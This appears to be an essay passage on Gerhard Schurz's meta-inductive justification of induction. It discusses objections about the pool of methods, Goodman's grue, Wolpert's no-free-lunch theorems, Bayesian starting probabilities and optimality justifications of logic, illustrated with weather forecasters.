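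Henderson thinks that even with a strong enough premise, justifying meta-induction does not justify induction. It is not reasonable to rely on a coin just because one toss happens to agree with careful scientific reasoning. Similarly, Mia's forecast may agree with Ivy's, but Ivy's rule works, if it does, because of how the weather behaves, not because Mia favours it. The comparison with the coin is not quite fair, because Mia follows Ivy because of Ivy's record, not by accident. Still, Henderson seems right that this does not justify induction as a method, though it may justify particular forecasts, which is enough for someone deciding whether to eat the bread.

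Sterkenburg makes a similar point about time. Mia favours induction now, but she would drop it if it began to fail, so the argument does not show that we should always follow it. In 2024 Schurz accepted this, saying that the support for any scientific theory also depends on the evidence so far. He took more seriously the complaint that the argument covers only the next event, and answered it with games about events much further ahead. Some events, such as the next ice age, are too far off to wait for, so forecasters may also "predict" past events that they did not use in designing their methods. If the best forecasts in many such games depend on how often events happened and not on their order, he thinks we may apply them to later times too. But these games can only show how methods did over past intervals, and Schurz grants that a law meant to hold for all time needs support from principles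 other than predictive success.

### Who gets into the pool?

The theorem covers a finite pool of methods. If the pool contained every possible method, one of them would predict everything correctly by luck, and Mia could not know in advance which one. Schurz replies that people can consider only finitely many methods. But scientists keep inventing new ones, so Sterkenburg thinks Mia has to be optimal for a pool that keeps growing. Schurz therefore lets new methods join during the game and credits each with Mia's success rate for the rounds it missed. Her shortfall still shrinks to zero if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

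Bakshi raises two problems about what is in the pool. One is how to tell which methods count as inductive, which Schurz must know to check induction's record. Schurz and Thorn had suggested borrowing Norton's account, on which local facts make an induction good, but Bakshi answers that this account can conflict with Schurz's. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. Norton counts this as a good induction because a principle of crystallography supported it, but her method did not yet have the record that Schurz requires. Schurz could do without Norton's account here, because he needs no exact definition of induction. Sterkenburg suggests comparing science with rivals such as horoscopes, which is enough to settle which has done better.

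Bakshi's other, more serious problem comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Methods can differ in the same way. Suppose Nina makes the same forecasts as Ivy until the end of this year and the opposite forecasts from then on. On 31 December their records are identical, so Mia gives them equal weight. If Ivy forecasts a 0.9 chance of a dry New Year's Day, Nina forecasts 0.1 and Mia forecasts 0.5.

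Schurz replies by excluding methods like Nina's because they are more complex than they need to be. Bakshi objects that this relies on the inductive assumption that simpler methods will do better. Schurz also proves that a variant of meta-induction that tracks only the basic rules, here Ivy's and Colin's, does about as well in the long run as any method that switches between them, provided the switches become rare enough. So Mia doesn't need to track Nina, because if the weather does reverse in January, Mia will soon shift her weight to Colin.

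This is a good reason not to worry about missing out on Nina's success, but it does not justify the forecast for New Year's Day. One bad day makes almost no difference to a long-run success rate, so the theorem holds whether or not Nina is in the pool. But only people who leave her out get the forecast that induction recommends. Hume could ask what entitles us to leave her out, just as he could ask why we accept our science instead of a second science whose laws last only until the end of the year.

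### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the machine learning theorist David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems. According to these theorems, every method of prediction does equally well when averaged over all possible worlds, which seems to contradict Schurz.

Three days, each dry or wet, have eight possible sequences. If the first two days are dry, two sequences remain, one with a dry third day and one with a wet third day. Ivy is right in one and Colin in the other. The same is true after any other beginning, so if all sequences count equally, Ivy and Colin have the same average.

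Mia's success is also the same on average. This is consistent with Schurz's theorem because the theorem compares her with the other methods in each sequence separately. In most long sequences the weather has no pattern, and she is slightly behind whichever method was luckiest. In the few where one method does very well, she does nearly as well. Compared with Ivy alone, she is a little behind in many sequences and far ahead in the few where Ivy's rule fails badly, and these differences cancel out if every sequence has the same weight. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, adds that in the long run, equal weights give a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are infinitely many of them.

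Wolpert denies that his theorems depend on giving every sequence the same probability. He has proved another version by averaging over all the ways of assigning probabilities to sequences. Schurz replies that weighting all those assignments equally amounts to the same assumption one level up, which seems right. Giving every sequence the same probability is also less neutral than it looks, because it rules out learning about the future from experience. Even after a thousand dry days, the probability of another would still be one half.

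### Where Bayesians start

Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule. For example, someone who learns that it is raining rules out every possibility in which it is not, and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities the same.

Philosophers have a priori arguments for much of this. Pettigrew (2024), in *Review of Gerhard Schurz Optimality Justifications*, compares Schurz's approach with an argument by the philosopher James M. Joyce that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 60% sure that tomorrow will be dry and 60% sure that it will not. If we measure her error by squared distance from the truth, it will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever happens. If she were 50% sure of each, it would always be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. She can work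 this out without checking the weather. Similar arguments support the rule for revising beliefs, because someone who plans to revise them differently must expect, by her own present probabilities, to end up less accurate.

No such argument settles the starting probabilities, and two starting points that both look even-handed can lead to different predictions. After twenty nourishing loaves, a person who began by treating every sequence of loaves as equally probable still gives a probability of one half that the next loaf will nourish. If she had instead treated every *proportion* of nourishing loaves as equally probable, a rule due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would make the probability (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.95.

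More evidence does not always help us choose between two hypotheses. If both imply the evidence, it leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, a difficulty that Karl Popper called "shattering" and that Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) review in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. One hypothesis might be that bread always nourishes, and the other that it nourishes only until the end of this year. Both imply that every loaf so far has nourished, so whichever was more probable at the start is still more probable by the same factor. When BonJour says that lasting tendencies are more probable than temporary ones, he is in effect proposing a starting probability and claiming to know it by insight.

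Schurz thinks we should let starting probabilities compete by putting forecasters with different ones into Mia's pool. Sterkenburg shows how close meta-induction and the Bayesian approach are. A Bayesian can give every method in a pool an equal starting weight, and after each event multiply a method's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. This is itself a form of meta-induction. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the event, its score falls short of the best method's by at most (ln *m*)/*n*. But Ivy and Nina have given the same probability to everything so far, so a Bayesian who includes both has no more reason than Mia to prefer Ivy to Nina.

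### What the proof relies on

Schurz's proof uses no induction, but it uses algebra and deduction. To apply it, Mia also needs accurate records of past forecasts and events, so she has to trust memory and observation. If the world began a minute ago with false records, the theorem would still be true, but she would give weight to the wrong methods. Her trust in the records needs separate support, perhaps from an entitlement of the kind Crispin Wright described.

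In *Optimality justifications*, Schurz (2018) claims that optimality arguments can stop the regress of reasons without dogma or circularity, and extends them to deduction and inference to the best explanation. The result is a form of foundationalism. Pettigrew reports that its basic beliefs are certain analytic truths and certain beliefs about one's own mind. Schurz wants reasons that people can recognise from the inside because he hopes they will help settle disagreements and give political decisions a secure basis.

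Schurz defends classical logic by arguing that people who use it lose nothing. Some logicians, for example, give the statement "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" a third value, "undetermined". A classical logician can instead say "It is undetermined whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow" and treat that whole sentence as true or false. He argues that we can translate the main rival logics into classical logic in this way, though he allows that a few may be able to express just as much. This gives someone choosing between logics a reason to choose the classical one. But we need logic to show that the translations work, so the argument, like earlier defences of modus ponens, does not help someone who doubts all deduction.

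Step 2 of the argument for induction is only the claim that, if the goal is to predict correctly, it is reasonable to use the best means available. This claim is neither a piece of mathematics nor a record of past success. Pettigrew explains that Schurz, like the later Quine, regards epistemology as a kind of engineering, which finds the best available means to a fixed goal. Step 2 therefore supports using the forecasts, but not yet believing them. Schurz adds that we have to act in any case, that our actions will show how probable we take things to be, and that our beliefs should agree with our actions. Sextus, who acted on appearances without believing them, would have rejected this last claim.

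Moderate empiricists have the most to gain from this. They can count the theorem as analytic and the track record as experience, so they need no third source of justification to answer Hume. Radical empiricists may face circularity again, because they hold that mathematics gets its support from the success of science, and they need induction to expect that success to continue.

Even a moderate empiricist has to explain why Nina does not belong in the pool. Her forecasts involve no contradiction, and they fit experience as well as Ivy's do. A rationalist will say we can simply see that her method is unreasonable. The empiricist can reply that nobody has time to consider every such method, but that is equally a reason to leave out Ivy and keep Nina. BonJour would also point out that he asked for a reason to think the next loaf will probably nourish us. Schurz's theorem does not provide one,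 because it would still be true if every method in the pool were about to fail.
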